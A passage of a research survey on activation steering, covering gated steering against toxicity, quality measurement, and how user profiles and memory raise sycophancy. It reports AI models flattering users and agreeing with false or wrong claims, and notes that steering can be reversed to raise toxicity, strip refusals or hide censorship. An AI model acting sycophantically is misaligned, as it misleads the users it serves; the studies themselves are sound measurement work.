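| CAA | 13.67 | 8.64 | 4.51 | 3.48 | 14.19 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 11.79 | 6.97 | 3.17 | 18.76 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 3.98 | 6.50 | 2.26 | 15.57 | 12.80 |

The gate lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAA alone reduced it from 29.39% to 14.19%, and adding the gate reduced it to 9.79%. MMLU accuracy fell from 74.19% to 73.05% without the gate and to 73.02% with it. Because the gate reduces the accuracy lost to steering, the team could steer toxic text more strongly, which lowered toxicity further at about the same accuracy.

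### Where the gate helps less

The improvement depends on the edit and the model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the gate lowered toxicity by only 2.8 points with LinEAS, compared with 4.4 with CAA and 4.9 with ITI.

The results also depend on where in each layer the developer applies the edit. Ordinary steering at strength 1 was compared with gated steering at strength 2 in four places. With LinEAS on Gemma, the gated version had slightly higher toxicity and slightly lower perplexity in three of the four, so neither version was clearly better there. With CAA on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, editing in one of the places gave zero toxicity but a perplexity above 100, both with and without the gate, so gating does not fix an edit that breaks the model.

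Training the gate and the LinEAS edit together gave mixed results. One version reduced Gemma's toxicity to 0.91%, the lowest any method reached within the budget, but left Qwen 2.5 7B's at 14.83%, higher than with a separately trained gate.

The gate is far from perfect. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, the classifiers were right 76% to 80% of the time. The team also compared the gate with human labels marking the toxic words in online comments. Given one toxic and one harmless word from the same comment, the gate was higher for the toxic word 70% to 76% of the time. That is fairly good for a classifier trained without word labels, but many harmless words next to an insult still get a strong push.

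When the team added heavy noise to the training activations, the gate stayed near 0.5 for every input, so DSAS behaved like ordinary steering at half strength. A poor gate therefore loses the advantage over ordinary steering but doesn't make steering worse.

To make the effect easy to inspect, the team steered a model away from bananas instead of toxicity. Given the start of a fairy tale, ordinary CAA made the model write about programming, while the gated version continued with an old man and his many children. When the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, gated CAA avoided bananas, but the text made no sense: the monkey lived in a numbered text file. Perplexity on Wikipedia would not reveal this problem, because the gate stays nearly closed on that text.

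### Other rules for when to steer

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tested three earlier conditional methods under the same budget. CAST compares the activations with a stored direction and decides once whether to steer the whole response. MERA calculates the smallest change that would bring an activation's estimated toxicity below a chosen limit. AlphaSteer learns a large matrix that should have almost no effect on harmless activations.

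| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| CAA with the DSAS gate | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

CAST did little on Gemma because it rarely started steering. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it beat the gated versions of both ITI and LinEAS and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. A single early decision about whether to steer may be good enough when a model is large enough for that decision to be accurate, but CAST still had a worse trade-off between toxicity and perplexity than DSAS. AlphaSteer has many more values to learn than the other methods, which is a disadvantage with so few sentences, and it might do better with more data.

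Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, also calculate the smallest sufficient push. If w and b are the weights and constant of a toxicity classifier, then w·t + b is its log-odds that the activation t will lead to toxic text. To bring the log-odds down to a limit s₀, the method moves t along the direction of w by

ε = (s₀ − b − w·t) / ‖w‖,

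where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the log-odds are already below the limit, ε is zero. For example, with a limit of −2 and ‖w‖ = 4, an activation with log-odds of 2 moves by −1, and one with log-odds of −3 stays where it is. Harmless activations therefore receive no edit at all, whereas the DSAS gate never closes completely. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, one version of this method lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's average Perspective score from 0.181 to 0.088, but perplexity rose from 13.7 to 21.3. A second version lowered the score only to 0.123, with lower perplexity than the original model.

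These methods might help simply because they steer less often. Eshraghi and colleagues tested this by fixing the share of tokens that each method could steer. On ordinary instructions, steering a random half of the tokens raised Gemma's perplexity from 23.0 to 30.2. Steering the half whose activations were furthest from the non-toxic direction raised it only to 24.5. A third rule also used recent tokens, so that it steered more for a lasting drift toward toxicity than for one bad word. It raised perplexity to 23.9.

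When the methods could steer only a small share of tokens, choosing those tokens by either of the two informed rules changed the target attribute, such as toxicity, fear or sadness, two to three times as much as choosing them at random. Steering a fixed share of tokens is still a poor fit for practical use, since a harmless response may need no steering and an abusive one may need it throughout.

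### GAPS and single dimensions

When the DSAS gate opens, it scales the edit across the whole activation. But many of the numbers in an activation, called dimensions, may have nothing to do with toxicity. Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence for this by penalizing LinEAS for each number it changed. On Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of the numbers reduced toxicity roughly as much as editing all of them, and perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved.

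Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, choose the dimensions again at every token. For dimension d, the new value is

h′_d = h_d + α × g × a_d × b_d × v_d,

where h_d is the original value, v_d the steering vector's value, α the steering strength and g a gate for the whole token, from either CAST or DSAS. The two new factors, a_d and b_d, are each 0 or 1.

The factor a_d is fixed in advance and is 1 only if the dimension distinguishes toxic from harmless text. To decide this, the method calculates how often a random toxic example has a higher value in that dimension than a random harmless one. A result of 50% means the dimension carries no information about toxicity. With 700 examples of each kind, the method keeps dimensions that score below about 39% or above about 61%.

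The factor b_d depends on the current token. The method fits one bell curve to the dimension's values on toxic text and another to its values on harmless text, and sets b_d to 1 if the token's value is more likely under the toxic curve. Suppose a dimension averages 3 on toxic text and 1 on harmless text, with equal spread. The curves cross at 2, so the method edits a value of 2.6 but leaves a value of 1.4 alone, even if the activation's other dimensions look toxic.

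Fereidouni and colleagues used the same budget as the DSAS study, but measured the probability the model gave to the correct MMLU answer instead of the model's accuracy. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with both factors | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
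| DSAS with b_d only | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS with both factors (GAPS) | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Most of the gain comes from b_d, which checks the current value. Adding a_d helped on Gemma but made DSAS slightly worse on Qwen3. Reaching 0.48% used nearly all of the permitted loss on MMLU, with the probability of the correct answer falling from 0.586 to 0.569. The 0.48% figure is also the best result from a range of strengths and comes without a margin of error, so a repeat of the experiment might show a smaller improvement.

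The advantage was smaller when the team used the method to remove other subjects, such as football or churches. On Gemma, DSAS alone left 68% of the original references to the subject, and GAPS still left 53%.

### CausalDetox and selected attention heads

Each attention step consists of several heads, which run in parallel and can draw different information from earlier tokens. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits only the heads that seem most responsible for toxic text. ITI usually picks the heads whose outputs best predict toxicity. But a head can predict toxicity without causing it, for example by responding to a topic that often attracts abuse.

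*CausalDetox* instead ranks heads by the estimated probability that text would be toxic if a feature of the head's output were present and not toxic if it were absent. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so the team estimates a lower bound on this probability from existing examples. They use a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and adjusts for context shared by all heads, such as the topic. The estimate is reliable only if that adjustment is adequate, and the team does not claim to have fully identified what causes toxic text inside the model.

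The method then adds a mean-difference vector to the chosen heads at every token, so it edits only part of the network but does so whether or not the text is toxic. Across four models and three datasets, its toxicity scores were lower than ITI's in all 12 comparisons, with differences of 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between the two halves of the data. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 0.250 to 0.208 with ITI and to 0.183 with *CausalDetox*. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 19.4 with ITI but stayed at 13.0 with *CausalDetox*.

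Stronger steering can quickly ruin the text. These results come from a dataset of toxic sentences that people had rewritten politely. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Model and number of heads | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.47 | 1.79 |
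| Mistral 7B, 18 heads | 5 | 0.046 | 71.76 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.411 | 12.56 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 7B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.439 | 17.11 | 1.88 |

The two toxicity scores close to zero come from barely readable text. The usable range of settings can also be narrow. At strength 5, Mistral's text was fluent with 10 edited heads but not with 18. On Qwen, doubling the strength raised perplexity without reducing toxicity.

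Wang and colleagues also tried using the stored examples most similar to each request to build a separate vector for it. This lowered Llama's toxicity score a little further, from 0.183 to 0.173, but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8 and required searching the stored examples for every request.

Two people rated a sample of 60 Llama outputs without knowing which method produced them. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the original model, 0.203 for ITI and 0.184 for *CausalDetox*. If each method had 60 outputs, the difference between the original model and *CausalDetox* is about three toxic outputs, which could easily be due to chance.

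### What a linear gate can miss

Almost all of these results come from open models with at most 8 billion weights. Outside researchers cannot edit the activations of large commercial models, so only the companies that run them could test the methods on them. Nearly all of the toxicity scores came from automatic classifiers. If a classifier mostly detects rudeness, a gate that does the same would score well, even if both missed hatred expressed politely.

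DSAS also assumes that a flat boundary separates toxic activations from harmless ones. This can fail when toxicity depends on a combination of two things. For example, agreeing with a hateful remark is toxic, and so is disagreeing with the statement that every religion deserves respect, but the opposite replies are harmless. If one number in the activation encoded whether the user's remark was hateful and another encoded whether the reply agreed, no straight line could separate the toxic cases from the harmless ones. A logistic classifier trained on equal numbers of all four cases would give each a 0.5 probability of being toxic.

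A later layer may combine the two facts into one number, and a linear gate could then work. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest a non-linear classifier for cases where a linear gate does not work, but they have not tested one. It would probably need more than 64 training sentences.

The tests on harmless text were also fairly easy. Wikipedia sentences and exam questions look nothing like online abuse, so a gate should stay nearly closed on them. Harmless text in African American English and replies that condemn hate speech would be harder, because Perspective, which supplied the training labels, tends to misjudge both. A useful test would measure the gate and output quality on these cases.

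### Reversing the edit

A vector that reduces toxicity can also raise it. Zhang and colleagues state that adding their vector strengthens an attribute and subtracting it removes the attribute. To raise toxicity with CAA or ITI, a developer only has to change the sign of the steering strength. With LinEAS, they can swap the toxic and non-toxic sentences before training.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge that people could use activation steering for censorship or to get around a model's safeguards, but argue that their gate adds no new ability to produce harmful text. That seems right, since anyone who can edit a model's activations can usually retrain it as well. These edits protect users only when a trustworthy operator runs the model, because someone running an open model on their own computer can leave them out.

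Gated steering could make censorship harder for users to notice. In the banana experiment, only 32 sentences about a subject were enough to make a model avoid it, and an operator could instead use sentences about a protest or a political party. Steering every token would damage unrelated answers, which might alert users to the censorship. A gate would leave those answers almost normal.

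## Setting the strength and measuring what it costs in quality

The range of steering strengths that change an attribute without ruining the text varies by model, attribute and task, so developers have to find it by testing. The strength they choose also depends on which kinds of damage their tests can detect.

### A procedure for choosing the strength

The developer first sets a quality budget, the largest acceptable loss on each measure of quality, as in the DSAS experiments. Setting the budget before seeing any results removes the temptation to relax it for a method that controls the attribute unusually well. The remaining steps are:

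1. Generate responses to one set of prompts at many strengths, including zero.
2. Score the responses at each strength for the attribute and for every kind of quality in the budget.
3. Plot control against quality to get the trade-off curve.
4. Choose the strength that gives the most control within the budget.
5. Test that strength on new prompts, then on the other tasks and languages that users will bring.

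The worked example uses figures from *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), a study of summarization published at EACL in 2026. The study used a steering vector to make summaries simpler or more complex. GPT-5 mini rated the summaries from 0 to 1, and each figure is an average over 250 samples.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
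| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Suppose a developer will accept a loss of up to 0.05 in both faithfulness and fluency. For simpler summaries, the best strength is 0.5, because steering harder makes them no simpler. For more complex ones, it is −1, which lowers simplicity from 0.80 to 0.17 and reduces faithfulness and fluency by 0.04 each. A strength of −1.5 would lower simplicity by only another 0.03 and fluency by 0.22. If the developer would accept a loss of only 0.02, they would have to stop at −0.5.

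A check that takes little compute can rule out some settings before this test. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) discarded any setting that moved the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering had more effect on refusals and hallucination, but its unintended effects often more than doubled. The filter can't replace the other tests, because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change and not whether the output gets worse.

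The chosen strength needs to be tested on new prompts because the strength that scores best on one set probably does so partly by chance. Testing on new tasks matters even more, as Subbiah and colleagues found when they moved from short questions to emails and summaries.

### What each quality measure misses

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model gives to the tokens in a text. If that mean is 0.1, the perplexity is 10. After a text has repeated the word "and" a dozen times, a model might give another "and" a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of about 1.1. By this measure, the broken text looks far more fluent than ordinary prose. In one example from Braun and colleagues, strong steering away from toxicity reduced a news summary to little more than "and" repeated.

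Other studies, including the one on DSAS, measure how well the steered model predicts sentences written by people. Repetitive output can't affect this measure, but the measure also doesn't assess the text that the steered model writes.

Counting distinct word pairs detects repetitive loops, and Braun and colleagues found it the most sensitive of their automatic measures at moderate strengths. However, simple language also repeats words. At strength 0.5 in the table above, the share of distinct pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.88 although the summaries were as fluent as before. Comparing a summary with a human-written one has a similar fault, since a deliberately upbeat summary will resemble a neutral one less even if everything in it is true.

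In most knowledge tests the model only has to pick a letter, so they can't detect responses that become incoherent after three sentences. They also test abilities that steering may hardly affect. In the experiments by Siu and colleagues, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average, whatever they steered. Social behaviors, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, changed by more than 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

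Model judges can read whole responses, but they grade only what their instructions mention. A common instruction for grading relevance is to consider only whether the response is on topic, so a confident wrong answer gets full marks. Bas and Novak (2025) add in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that a judge may rate a caricature of a trait higher than a subtle and realistic version.

Judges can still be useful when their scores are averaged over many responses. In a check of the judge prompts used by AxBench, an earlier benchmark for steering, five people each scored 30 steered responses. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as one person's scores correlated with another's (0.57). Both correlations are too low to rely on a single rating.

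Human raters notice awkward prose, but they can't recognize an invented fact unless they check the source. Braun and colleagues had people check 25 news summaries per setting against their sources. Without steering, a Llama model with 1 billion weights contradicted its sources 4 times. Steering toward negative sentiment at strength 1.5 raised this to 10, and steering toward positive sentiment raised it to 9. For a model with 8 billion weights, the corresponding counts were 1, 3 and 4, too low to rule out chance. The inventions tended to match the direction of steering. For example, a model steered toward positive sentiment sometimes made up good news. Checking sources is slow, so such samples are small, but none of the automatic fluency measures would have found these errors.

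### SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a set of tests that covers far more kinds of damage than earlier comparisons. The paper uses it to test 19 activation-steering methods, two prompting methods, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA on Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

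Each method had to make responses express a given concept, and most methods faced 500 concepts in turn. The training data for each concept were 72 pairs of responses to the same instruction, one expressing the concept and one avoiding it. SteerScope then applies 15 metrics:

- **Control:** how clearly a response expresses the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2.
- **Side effects (11 metrics):** relevance to the user's instruction, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, compliance with exact instructions, belief in common misconceptions, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.
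- **Reliability (3 metrics):** how much of the effect survives in other languages, how many training examples the method needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets.

Yang and colleagues ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths. They expressed each side effect as a share of its scale, averaged the 11 shares and plotted the average against control. On both models, no activation method achieved more control than the better prompting method without larger combined side effects. That prompting method puts a short instruction, which DeepSeek-V3.2 writes for each concept, before the user's request.

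This result hardly depends on counting all 11 side effects equally. The team tried a million random weightings, and in at least 99.8% of them no other method had both more control and smaller side effects than prompting. When the weightings heavily favored a few metrics, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who wants more control than the prompt provides may still choose another method and accept the extra side effects.

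The strongest alternative to prompting was A-PSR, which learns a steering direction for every layer and a gate that adjusts the strength at each token. It learns from the same written instructions as the prompting method. The table compares several methods on 50 concepts that apply to ordinary text, with English prompts. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score, on a scale from 0 to 2. "Fixed prompt" is an instruction to include the concept even if it makes no sense. HyperSteer is a network that generates a steering vector from a description, and DiffMean is the difference between two average activations.

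| Method | Control gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Control gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
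| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 |
| DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

On the 2B model, A-PSR gained 0.355 more control than the written prompt (1.312 − 0.957) but lost 0.373 more relevance (0.484 − 0.111). It also lost some fluency. The trade-off was better on the 9B model, where it gained 0.326 more control and lost 0.160 in relevance and 0.062 in fluency.

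Older benchmarks would have ranked A-PSR first. The usual overall score is the harmonic mean of control, relevance and fluency, and A-PSR raised it by 0.947 on the 2B model, compared with 0.844 for the written prompt. Because this score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, a method can raise its average a lot by getting at least a trace of the concept into more responses.

It also leaves out nine of SteerScope's 11 side effects. On the 9B model, A-PSR lost 10% of the scale for relevance and 5% for fluency, but the average over all 11 was 12%. So the other nine were probably worse on average, although the comparison is rough because the 12% comes from a wider set of concepts.

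The result for DiffMean matters most for personalization, because UPSHIFT and the style vectors of Subbiah and colleagues are differences of the same kind. On the 9B model, DiffMean achieved less than half as much control as the written prompt and lost ten times as much relevance. SteerScope didn't test personal preferences or toxicity, however, and its task may exaggerate the loss of relevance for both. Working an unrelated concept into an answer almost has to make it less relevant, whereas a reply can become warmer or less abusive and stay on topic. The ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over to these uses than the size of the losses.

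### Other languages and fewer examples

Yang and colleagues kept each method's strength fixed and repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Control usually carried over, but the side effects often grew, so a developer who checked only the target attribute in a new language could miss them. On the 2B model, HyperSteer gained about 0.80 in control both in English and in the other languages, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.343 in English to 0.721 in the others, and its loss of fluency rose from 0.156 to 0.446.

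Of the 13 methods that worked reasonably well in English on this model, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages. Prompting was one of the 11, but it still lost only 0.197.

Methods that learn from examples also had trouble when examples were scarce. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR fell behind the written prompt even on the usual overall score. On the 2B model, A-PSR gained 0.63 and the prompt gained 0.79; on the 9B model, the gains were 0.91 and 1.06. This is a serious disadvantage for adapting responses to new users, since a prompt needs no examples if the user can say what they want.

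The comparison covers only one family of fairly small models, and the judge rated responses of at most 128 tokens. The team chose each method's strength on the same prompts it used for the English scores, and acknowledges that this may make the results slightly optimistic. The prompting methods had no strength to tune, so only the other methods could have benefited.

### Which attributes suit a steering vector

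The loss in quality also depends on the attribute. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and compared the results with prompting the same model to adopt them. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly the responses showed each behavior, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
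| Familiar types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts that an imitation of Marie Curie requires. If so, vectors should work better for preferences about tone than for preferences that depend on knowledge. Of these categories, personality traits are the closest to what users usually ask for, but no user judged the responses. Reducing toxicity was not one of the targets.

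Steering reduced coherence and relevance much more than prompting did. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4.

These averages probably exaggerate how much well-tuned steering reduces quality. They cover all trials, and the experiments included strengths from 1 to 20, with coherence and relevance close to zero at the top of that range. Bas and Novak don't state which strengths went into the averages. Their curves, which are more informative, show that the behavior became clearer as strength rose to a low or moderate level and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

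Across the 50 behaviors, the distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how well the steering vector worked, so it is little use for predicting performance in advance. Collecting more examples seemed to help more. For a vegan persona, vectors made from larger sets could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

### Side effects on other behavior

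Steering can also change behavior not obviously related to the target. Siu and colleagues steered three models with up to 8 billion weights to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They used five methods and measured the effects on 18 datasets, including tests of flattery, moral judgment and political views.

Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total side effects. That is a share of squared changes, in which one change of 10 points counts as much as a hundred changes of 1 point. By simple count, 515 of the 990 changes were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The side effects were therefore far from uniformly bad, but the large ones were mostly harmful. (These figures leave out political views, for which neither direction counts as harm.)

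Their breakdown also shows that about 72% of the squared total came from suppressing refusals, which is a way of removing a model's safeguards. Few developers who want to personalize a model or make it less toxic would do that. Reducing bias, which is closer to reducing toxicity, accounted for only about 9% of the total. Its typical side effects were 3.7 points on social behaviors, 3.4 on moral judgment and 0.8 on reasoning. About three quarters of its squared total was harmful.

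Bias steering also had little effect, closing less than a fifth of the gap between the original scores and perfect ones. One of the two bias tests comes from ToxiGen and measures whether the model agrees with toxic statements about minorities. Such agreement is related to toxicity, but a model that rejects these statements might still write abusive text in response to a provocative prompt.

The side effects were hard to predict from one model to another. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A developer can't assume that a steering vector is safe because the same method was safe on a different model.

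### When activation steering is worth the cost

The main advantage of activation steering is its adjustable strength. Each prompting method in SteerScope provides one level of control, while A-PSR offers a range. On the 2B model, A-PSR reached a higher level of control than either prompt. On the 9B model, the blunt fixed prompt scored slightly higher than A-PSR, 1.453 against 1.410, but lost more than twice as much relevance. A-PSR may therefore be the better choice on either model for a developer who needs the concept to be prominent in nearly every response.

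Weak steering can occasionally help with other tasks. Yang and colleagues found that some methods at low strength raised the 2B model's MMLU score. Reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so slight disturbance alone doesn't explain the improvement. It probably came from a connection between the concept and the skills tested, so a developer can't count on it when steering for a different attribute.

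Steering only when necessary is another way to limit the damage, but the evidence is mixed. The DSAS gate allowed larger reductions in toxicity within the same limit on quality loss. Siu and colleagues used CAST, which decides from the prompt whether to steer. When they steered refusals, it reduced side effects without weakening control. It worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary instructions and CAST steered when it shouldn't have. Braun and colleagues turned steering off at any token where the activation already showed the attribute strongly. This reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened control.

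Their most useful result is that prompting and steering work well together. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights on summaries of chats, news and scientific papers. Prompting alone barely affected quality. With the smallest Llama model, it moved average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. A steering vector moved it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, but strengths that high also began to damage the text. In larger models, prompting had about as much effect as steering.

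This is a better result for simple vectors than DiffMean's in SteerScope. The difference in targets may explain it, since a summary can have a positive tone throughout without changing its subject.

When Braun and colleagues combined an instruction with a steering vector on a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, a strength of 0.5 moved sentiment by about 0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. The combination did more damage than steering alone at any given strength, so it helps only because it needs less strength. A developer could start with an instruction and add a weak vector only if the instruction isn't enough. Users might plausibly want to adjust sentiment and reading level, but the study measured these with classifiers and didn't ask users.

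The study also directly tested steering summaries away from toxicity. This produced no measurable reduction because the unsteered summaries were hardly ever toxic. Strong steering also made the text repetitive, so the best strength for a task like this is zero.

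## When adapting to the user makes answers less true

A personalized answer can be fluent, relevant and suited to the user's taste but still be wrong. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or good judgment warrant disagreement. Personalization can encourage sycophancy because people tend to approve of agreement, so a system that learns from their approval may learn to agree. A stored profile can also lead a model to treat the user's beliefs as relevant to unrelated questions.

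### Why approval rewards agreement

Suppose a user with a false belief compares a response that agrees with one that corrects it. Agreement adds 0.6 logits to a response's appeal, and an error that the user notices subtracts 2. The user then chooses the agreeing response 65% of the time if they miss the error and 20% of the time if they notice it. If they notice one error in five, they choose it in 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 20% = 56% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score the false response higher.

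People's actual preferences for agreement seem fairly weak on average. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices between responses. In the one released by Anthropic, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. On Arena, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values, they were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%.

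Much of this preference for agreeable responses is harmless, because agreeing with a true claim is correct. But when users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Arena's voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. The reward therefore depends on who compares the responses and what the researchers ask them to judge.

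In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update went to all users, so the incident shows the danger of training on approval more than that of stored profiles.

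Automated graders can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the team then trained one copy of a small Llama model with rules that emphasized the value and another with rules that emphasized its opposite. The models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, but the team had picked values likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

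### A profile placed before the question

To measure the effect of a profile, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular invented user. The messages contained claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Fourteen models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. Another language model then judged whether each response had failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. In a check on 299 responses, the judge model matched the majority human label 92% of the time.

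| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and code | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with an invented user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about science, mathematics and code, no profile | −1.45 |

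The long conversations contained about 32,000 tokens. A different user's profile changed little, so the effect does not come simply from adding a profile. The user's manner had a much larger effect. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot.

Every model became more sycophantic with a matching profile, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. Newer models may be less affected, but the experiment did not isolate the reason for the difference. The messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users receive sycophantic responses.

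*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. Five models then answered ten requests for advice adapted from Reddit posts. In each case, other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

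| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with a memory profile (points) | Change with the full conversation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three models, a short profile distilled from the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. This may be partly because the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalize. Even conversations that contained nothing about the user raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect can come from a long context of any kind.

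The students also rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation.

### What a memory system keeps and discards

A memory system extracts short notes from old conversations and adds them to later prompts. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested what happens when those conversations contain a mistake. They took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree, and for each one generated a conversation in which a user expressed a misconception that would lead to a wrong answer. A model then answered the original question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems.

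Their measure of sycophancy is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without context but answered with the user's wrong option once it had the context. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

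Across the five models tested, memory raised sycophancy by up to about 40 percentage points over the whole conversation. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, it rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. These large increases were all on moral questions, where a model might take a stored value as the standard the user wants it to apply. The results on science and medicine are better evidence about factual error, and GPT-5.2's sycophancy rose by only two or three points in those subjects.

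The notes cause trouble partly because they omit the assistant's side of the conversation. If a user claims that a drug is safe in pregnancy and the assistant explains that it isn't, a system that records only the claim loses the correction. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant push back instead of supporting the user, sycophancy on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% under Mem0. Under Zep, which retains some of the assistant's replies, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's figure fell to 6.9%, because the retraction came from the user.

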